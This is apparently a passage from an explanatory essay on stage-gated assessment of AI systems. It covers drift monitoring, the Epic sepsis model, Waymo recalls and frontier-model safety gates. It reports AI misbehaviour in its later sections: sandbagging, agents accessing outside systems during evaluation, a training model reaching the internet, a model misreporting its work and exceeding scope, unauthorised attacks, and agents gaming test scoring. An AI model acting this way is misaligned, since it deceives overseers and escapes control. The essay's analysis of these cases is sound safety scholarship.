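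It is also uncertain how well artificial changes predict real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests this for chest X-ray classifiers by altering images to imitate a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, then checking the predictions against real images from those groups. The artificial images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every scanner comparison and in 83% of the comparisons by sex. This helps in deciding what to test next, but a gate with a threshold of 0.1% also requires the size of the change, which is harder to predict than its direction.

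Subgroup tests need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of crouching workers, the team needs about 3,000 encounters with them and no misses. If crouching workers make up 2% of all encounters, collecting that many from ordinary recordings would take seven and a half years. Staging encounters is faster, but volunteers who know they are in a test may not crouch the way a mechanic does.

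Testing can reach full scenario coverage with very little data. Five conditions with three values each make 243 combinations. If the team tests each one once and the train stops every time, coverage is 100%. But those results show, with 95% confidence, only that the average failure rate across the combinations is below about 1.2%.

Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. The 243 combinations would omit a worker stepping out from between wagons unless someone included where a person first becomes visible. The drivers and mechanics who work in the depot are more likely to think of this than the engineers who train the detector, so the operator should ask them before the first gate.

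## Whether a pass remains valid once the system is in use

At the first three gates, the assessors judge documents or a model that don't change during the assessment. Assessment at the operation gate never ends, because everything it covers can change while the train is in service. For example, winter brings fog that the cameras have never recorded. Workers get used to the driverless train and stop looking up when they hear the bell. The lens clouds with age, and engineers install a newer model. The operator has to notice such changes and decide which gates to repeat.

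### Inputs, correct answers and updates

The joint probability of an input x and its correct output y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for x. A change in inputs affects P(x). For example, when the depot moves work to the night shift, the mix of images changes, but the correct answer for each image stays the same.

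Concept drift is a change in the second factor, the relationship between an input and its correct label. Suppose the annotators labelled workers on a walkway two metres from the rails as clear of the train. The operator then buys wider wagons that overhang the walkway, so the same image needs the opposite label.

An update changes the model without changing either factor. The operator knows when it updates the model, so it can test each new version before release, but it may not know that a supplier has changed the camera's software.

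Engineers can detect a change in inputs without labels by comparing recent images with a reference set. To detect concept drift, they need correct labels or a colleague who tells them what has changed.

### False alarms about changing inputs

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, compared five drift detectors on a table of personal and income data over 30 simulated days. The population stability index, which the depot team used to find its shortage of night images, often raised false alarms on small samples. Although nothing had changed, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200.

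Most of this is due to chance. With a large reference set, k groups and n new records, random variation alone produces an average index of about (k − 1)/n. Singh used ten groups, so the average for 50 records would be 0.18, close to his alarm level of 0.2. He also checked 14 features at once. The depot has about 55 encounters a day. If the team compares only day and night, the average due to chance is 0.018, so a daily check is practical. With ten groups, the team would have to pool several days of data.

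A detector that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real changes. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of Singh's five detectors, raised almost no alarms on days without a change, but it also detected almost none of the changes he introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a large change. It reportedly raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days, which seems too low, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate should produce about 1.5 in that time even for a single feature.

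An alarm also does not show that the model has become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, which studies chest X-rays, distinguishes between changes that a test can detect, changes that affect information the classifier uses, and changes that reduce its performance. For example, new floodlights in the depot might alter every image, yet the detector might still find everyone. Monitoring only performance is also a mistake. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether X-ray data had changed when COVID-19 appeared.

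### When the correct answers arrive late

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that sounds when a classifier's precision falls by more than 5%. When the correct labels were available immediately, the alarm sounded shortly after the decline began. A one-week delay in the labels delayed the alarm by several 1.7-day steps, and with a one-month delay it never sounded. The simulation lasted only about 33 days, so the alarm might have sounded in a longer one. But in mental health, the paper's example field, labels can take a year to arrive.

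The depot operator has a radar record every day. Suppose fog raises the miss rate to 1 in 1,000, and the radar picks up 90% of the people the camera misses. The average wait for the first recorded miss is then:

1 / (55 × 0.001 × 0.9) = 20 days

In that time the detector misses about one person. If the records took another month to reach the assessors, the wait would be 50 days and the detector would miss about three people.

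Some tools use the model's own confidence to estimate its performance without labels. If a model gives 100 answers with a well-founded confidence of 90% each, about 90 should be right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates are typically too optimistic under concept drift. After the operator buys wider wagons, the detector's confidence that people on the walkway are safe would stay the same, even if some of them were now in the wagons' path.

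### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals face the same difficulty with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than deep learning, but stage gates would apply to it the same way.

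In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning the model had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The review pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

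*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard alert settings, detected 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, 100 hospital stays with seven cases of sepsis would produce about 19 alerts, two of them correct, and five patients with sepsis would trigger no alert.

The requirements gate was the best chance to catch this. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, though its analysis was not wrong. Billing codes are a poor record of when an illness began, so a doctor reviewing the requirements could have objected before anyone built the model. Design reviewers could have questioned the use of antibiotic orders as an input, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually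 suspects an infection already.

Each hospital could also have run the model silently on its own patients before switching on the alerts, since results vary with the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

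Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different method and which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
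| Correct alerts, with settings that find 60% of sepsis patients | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at least 74% of its alerts are still false. To find 60% of sepsis patients, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 could miss far more patients than it expected. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

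In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the study that exposed its weakness.

### A recall that began with an update

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), some cars slowed or stopped for a school bus but then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

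The software had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way and should move on.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The cars received 12 citations and hit nobody.

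Testing at the implementation gate, reopened for the August release, could have caught the fault. The test would have needed a stopped school bus, a car that appeared to be blocking it, and enough time for the bus to switch off its lights. A team that repeats only the tests for the part it changed might omit this one, because the feature that moved the car was old. The fault was instead caught at the operation gate, on public roads.

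In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

### Monitors, fallbacks and withdrawal

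A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs while the system is in use. If something looks wrong, it triggers a fallback, which is a simpler and safer behaviour. On the depot train, a monitor checks for unusual images, and the fallback is to stop.

Monitors can also miss unusual objects or flag ordinary ones. The train stopped for 99 of 100 staged unusual objects, which supports a detection rate of at least about 95% with 95% confidence. Assume a 95% detection rate, 1 unusual encounter in every 1,000, and a monitor that flags 1% of the ordinary ones. In a year of 20,000 encounters, the monitor would stop the train correctly 19 times and needlessly about 200 times. Staff who see ten false stops for each useful one may start to override the monitor.

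How often a monitor runs also matters. The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, but only about 4% of the individual alerts were correct.

A human fallback can also fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin two months after Waymo installed its fix. The car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Waymo could have required a second opinion before the car moved, though some stops would have been longer.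 An assessor at the operation gate therefore has to measure the assistants' error rate as well as the software's.

Withdrawal criteria state when a system must leave service, wholly or in part, and they work best if the operator sets them before an incident. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025) noted this request in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and, on NHTSA's behalf, asked the company for its plans. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

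Restricting a service protects people during the weeks engineers spend looking for the cause of a failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that after an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo restricted its service the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It had no permanent remedy yet. In November, Waymo also halted driving on US freeways while it worked on a fix for cars that entered closed lanes, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. California had already barred its cars from freeways.

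Rolling back to an earlier version of the software is faster than writing a fix, but it helps only if an update caused the fault. The old detector would also ignore people on the walkway. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares a policy that chooses among these three responses with a simpler one. On five data streams, the three-response policy retrained the model less often before the first planned change, but its overall result was at least as good as the simpler policy's on only one stream.

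### How regulators handle updates

Under US vehicle law, manufacturers certify their own products, so Waymo could release its August software without prior approval. Medical regulators usually want to assess important changes first, which slows down a company that retrains its model every few months.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit with their application for a device. A plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024.

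An update plan that fixes the thresholds before anyone has seen the new model's results can still allow a slow decline if it compares each version only with the previous one. Six updates that each lose half a percentage point of recall add up to a loss of three points.

China's review guidance for deep learning software that supports medical decisions, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, usually requires new approval for changes to the algorithm. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the update needs approval when its test results differ by a statistically significant amount from those the regulator last approved. Every update needs suitable tests, whether or not it needs approval.

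Statistical significance is a weak safeguard when failures are rare. The depot detector missed three people in 5,000 encounters. If a retrained version missed 11 in a separate test of the same size, the difference would not quite be significant at the usual 5% level. A safety gate should instead require evidence that the new version meets the target.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan post-market monitoring and to collect and analyse performance data while a system is in use. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

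These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Trains remain mostly under railway law, so the depot operator may have to write its own rules for reopening gates.

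### Which gates the depot has to reopen

| Change | Requirements | Design | Implementation | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera | Only if the field of view changes | Timing and data plan | All tests of the model, with the new camera | All tests |
| New site | Hazards, braking and number of encounters | Data plan | Tests on encounters from the new site | All tests |
| Retrained model | No | Only if the data plan, network or objective function changes | All tests of the model | All tests |

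A new camera can change colours, sharpness and how images look at night. The operator can mount it beside the old one and record the same encounters with both. Four weeks of paired recordings are enough to reveal a large difference but not to confirm the miss rate. The Chinese guidance requires medical manufacturers to list compatible imaging equipment by maker, model and performance, or to justify setting no equipment requirements. With a similar list, the depot's maintenance staff would know which replacement cameras need a new assessment.

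At a new site, even the definition of a miss may be wrong. Suppose one track slopes down by 2%. Gravity reduces the train's braking from 0.5 to about 0.3 m/s², so it needs 12.7 metres to stop instead of 7.7. With the 4.2 metres it covers before the brakes act, the total is 16.9 metres, but the definition lets the detector report a person as late as 15 metres away. The detector could meet every threshold from the first depot and the train would still hit someone. The team has to set a longer distance and count the misses again.

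Retraining the model doesn't change the hazards, but the team has to repeat the tests, as it did after adding the night images. It also has to check the monitors. If the new training data include images of fog, the monitor for unusual images needs them too, or it will keep stopping the train in conditions that the detector can now handle. Until the new detector passes, the team can run it in shadow mode and keep the old one in control.

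### What a later failure says about the earlier pass

Supporters of stage gates argue that repeated assessment keeps a pass meaningful. A claim of reliability holds only under stated conditions, so a pass issued before the wider wagons arrived was correct at the time but is no longer valid. The operator can tell from monitoring when a pass has expired.

Critics reply that if a gate has to stay open during operation, the earlier passes never established reliability in use. A monitor records the first missed detection only after someone has already been in danger in front of the train.

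Each side is right about different failures. The supporters' account fits failures caused by changed conditions, as with the wagons. But the first Epic model would have failed even if nothing had changed, because its definition of sepsis was unsuitable from the start. An operator can tell these cases apart by recording whether each failure happened within the approved conditions, since failures within them are evidence against the gates.

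Operating the system can also supply evidence that the first gates could not. For example, the depot could collect the 30,000 encounters without a miss that it still needs, provided the radar reliably records every miss. But the count restarts each time the model is retrained. With monthly retraining, no version would accumulate more than about 1,700 encounters. Even with no misses, that would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below 0.18%, which is 18 times the target.

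## Whether stage gates fit general-purpose models

The depot detector performs one task, and it can't hurt anyone until someone connects it to the brakes. The four-stage scheme depends on both conditions. Its first gate checks a list of required functions, and its next two are based on the assumption that a bad model does no damage during development. Large general-purpose models, which people use for anything from translation to writing software, are less likely to meet either condition.

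### Tests of ability in place of a requirement

The developer of a general-purpose model can't define what counts as a failure in every use, or estimate an operational profile for uses that customers haven't come up with yet. Standards for large models therefore measure abilities. GB/T 45288.2-2025, a Chinese national standard that took effect in February 2025, lists 30 tasks that test understanding, such as answering questions about a chart, and 16 that test generation, such as writing code.

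The assessor chooses tasks according to the kinds of data the model handles. A text model has 12 basic tasks, including translation and summarising, and five enhanced ones, including mathematics. It must pass the basic tests before the enhanced ones begin. This is a small stage gate, but the standard gives no pass mark for it.

Each ability needs at least 200 test items, and the assessor averages the results of three runs. Even if a model makes no errors on 200 items, the upper 95% bound on its error rate is about 1.5%, which is 150 times the depot's limit. Rerunning the same items doesn't lower that bound. It can show how much the answers vary, but averaging hides that variation. A model with a 90% chance of answering each item correctly in each run averages 90%, but it answers only about 73% of the items correctly in all three runs.

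For open-ended answers, people give marks from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including truthfulness and harmfulness. A 5 for harmfulness means a firm refusal of every harmful request, and a 1 means the model may supply illegal or hateful content directly. Across 200 answers, the average is 4.9 if 195 get a 5 and five get a 1, but also if 180 get a 5 and 20 get a 4, which is much less worrying.

IEEE's standard for large models also starts from the model rather than a particular use. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation*, it specifies a reference architecture, general requirements for the functions and performance of software and hardware, and an evaluation framework.

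Such tests help buyers compare models, which is the problem the Chinese standard was written to solve. Supporters of stage gates can also argue that the missing requirement should be set for each application. If the depot operator uses a large model to pick urgent defects out of maintenance reports, the operator can define a miss as an urgent defect marked "routine", collect real reports and run all four gates. This works for the operator, but the developer must still decide whether to release the model, and does so without knowing most of its uses.

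### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers base part of that decision on capability thresholds, which concern the harm a model could enable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

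A capability threshold works almost the opposite way from the thresholds at the depot:

| | Reliability index | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | How well a system performs a required function | Whether a model could enable severe harm |
| If the result reaches the threshold | The stage passes | The developer has to add safeguards |
| If it doesn't | The team repeats the work or stops | Work continues without those safeguards |
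| Typical cause of a false pass | The test is too easy | The test fails to bring out what the model can do |

A model that answered every question wrongly would stay below every capability threshold. Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but still released the model.

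Under the last row of the table, a developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards benefits from a weak test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that all three company policies it compared included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a subject for research because it did not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

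### Harm before release

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The agents were not in service, so under the four-stage scheme they would still have been at the implementation stage, where a failed test is supposed to cause only delay.

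In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This hold amounts to a gate in the middle of the implementation stage.

Internal use can also reveal a model's failures before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and restored limited access.

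The August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rules announced in August were that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that training resumed on 1 October, with the models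 cut off from the internet.

### Safety cases for training runs

Safety cases usually concern a finished system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define them in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as arguments about deployment. The earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

OpenAI took up that idea on 29 September 2026, in guidelines for reinforcement learning. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, they recommend that developers:

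- review the training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further work
- isolate the training systems and let strong models try to break out of them
- keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects a serious problem.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the organisational parts of the proposal. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and the documents record dissenting views and remaining risks. Mowshowitz calls the full version a good list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Otherwise, a developer with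 strong containment could record no incidents while its models tried to escape every week.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim to have working ones yet. It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The depot team, by contrast, could at least describe the track, the train and the people near it.

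By November, part of the proposal had become a rule. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Whenever such a job requests output from a model, a central service called Control Room checks whether the job still has permission to run. This gate is harder to ignore than one that exists only in a project plan, but its value depends on the quality of the safety cases OpenAI approves.

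### The release OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. A different model was involved in the incident eight days earlier.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it was more likely to go beyond the task a user had authorised, sometimes using outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

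OpenAI has not stated a pass criterion. The public accounts give no index, threshold or number of test cases, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a limit set beforehand or managers decided against it after seeing the results. Either would be a real decision to stop, but only the first would be a stage gate as IEEE 2841 and similar schemes use the term.

Digital Trends reports that the new model had also improved in one respect, as it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope, according to the same report. In a weighted average, this gain could have masked the loss, but OpenAI evidently did not accept that trade-off.

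According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the deception and train the same base model further, rewarding the right behaviour. The depot team did something similar when it reopened the design stage. If OpenAI trains against the tests the model failed, it will need new tests to judge the next version.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. It describes three stages (research, use by employees, and release to customers), with a safety review before each of the last two.

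### Earlier gates and more of them

The 2026 incidents are good evidence for moving gates earlier. A release gate could not have prevented harm in July or September, because the models involved were still in testing or training. Mowshowitz wants many points at which someone can veto a model's training, use or release. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a model is not limited to one level of management.

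OpenAI's leaders have since proposed gates tied to growth in capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

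The proposed yardstick is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of pieces, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower values are better.

Perplexity suits an early gate because engineers can calculate it during training, before a model can do anything useful. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that developers divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a text, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of about 4.6,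 although neither predicts the text better. Pachocki also says that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without reaching the next limit.

Additional gates also add less protection if they rely on the same people, tests and monitors as the existing ones. OpenAI's monitor detected the September incident, but the delay came afterwards, when people had to act. Another test before training might not have shortened that delay.

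### Gates the developer judges

Critics of company-run gates object that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar internal bodies at Google DeepMind. None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a model at a gate.

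Commercial pressure can weaken a test by shortening it, even if the threshold for passing stays the same. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some evaluators only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, and that it used automated tools and tested nearly final models. Automation can save a lot of time, but a few days is not long to look for capabilities that nobody expected.

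Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. Acting without authorisation was one of the two reasons OpenAI held back the model's successor. OpenAI's internal tests compared the successor with GPT-6 Astra, which may have been a poor baseline.

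However, these gates have stopped development in practice. OpenAI gave up a planned release and stopped its most advanced training, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. A gate that never stopped anything would deserve much less trust. But one stopped model doesn't show how many others passed when they should have failed, and the decision binds only OpenAI.

OpenAI has proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not "approve or block deployments", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to go further and bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. It could make thresholds comparable, but the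 companies founding it would also be the ones under assessment.

Moving gates earlier makes independent judgement harder. An outside assessor can test a released model by using it, but needs access to the developer's data, logs and staff to judge a training run. Even the published perplexity figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom says third parties can't verify them. The case for early gates is therefore strongest when outsiders can inspect the developer's work.

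### Gates for AI-written software and agents

Organisations that use coding agents face a smaller version of the same problem, because agents produce changes faster than people can check them. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers, which found that autonomous agents increased code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

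Existing gates may also let more faults through as the number of changes grows. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 5% of them have a serious fault, and review misses one fault in ten. On average, one serious fault gets through every two weeks. With 280 changes a week and the same error rates, nearly three get through every two weeks.

Bhati proposes counting a change as finished only after it has passed review, testing, security, deployment and operational gates. Riskier changes would need more checks. A correction to a help page might need very few, while a change to a payment system would need automated code analysis, manual and automated tests, approval by the code's owner and a trial release to a small group of users. Bhati presents this as a framework for others to test and reports no new experiments.

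There is evidence for parts of the stage-gated approach. At Meta, a system that writes software tests discards those that fail objective checks. In one trial, 75% of its tests compiled, 57% passed reliably and only 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. Without those checks, engineers would have received many tests that added nothing.

Agents can also try to bypass the gate itself. In SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, agents exploited the scoring in 13.8% of attempts instead of solving the problem as intended. A second model helps as a reviewer only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The gate therefore needs some checks that the agent can't see or change.

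Agents that operate a computer for someone also need a gate for permissions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, and distinguishes the stage where a failure appears from the stage that made it possible. The scheme organises existing research, so it includes no measured failure rates.

Suppose the depot operator lets an agent order spare parts, and it buys 400 brake pads instead of 40. The failure appears in operation, but it could have begun in creation, if training rewarded completed orders more than correct ones, or in maintenance, if the supplier changed its order form and nobody retested the agent. Either way, the operator could have limited the damage at the deployment gate by requiring a person to approve any order above a set price.
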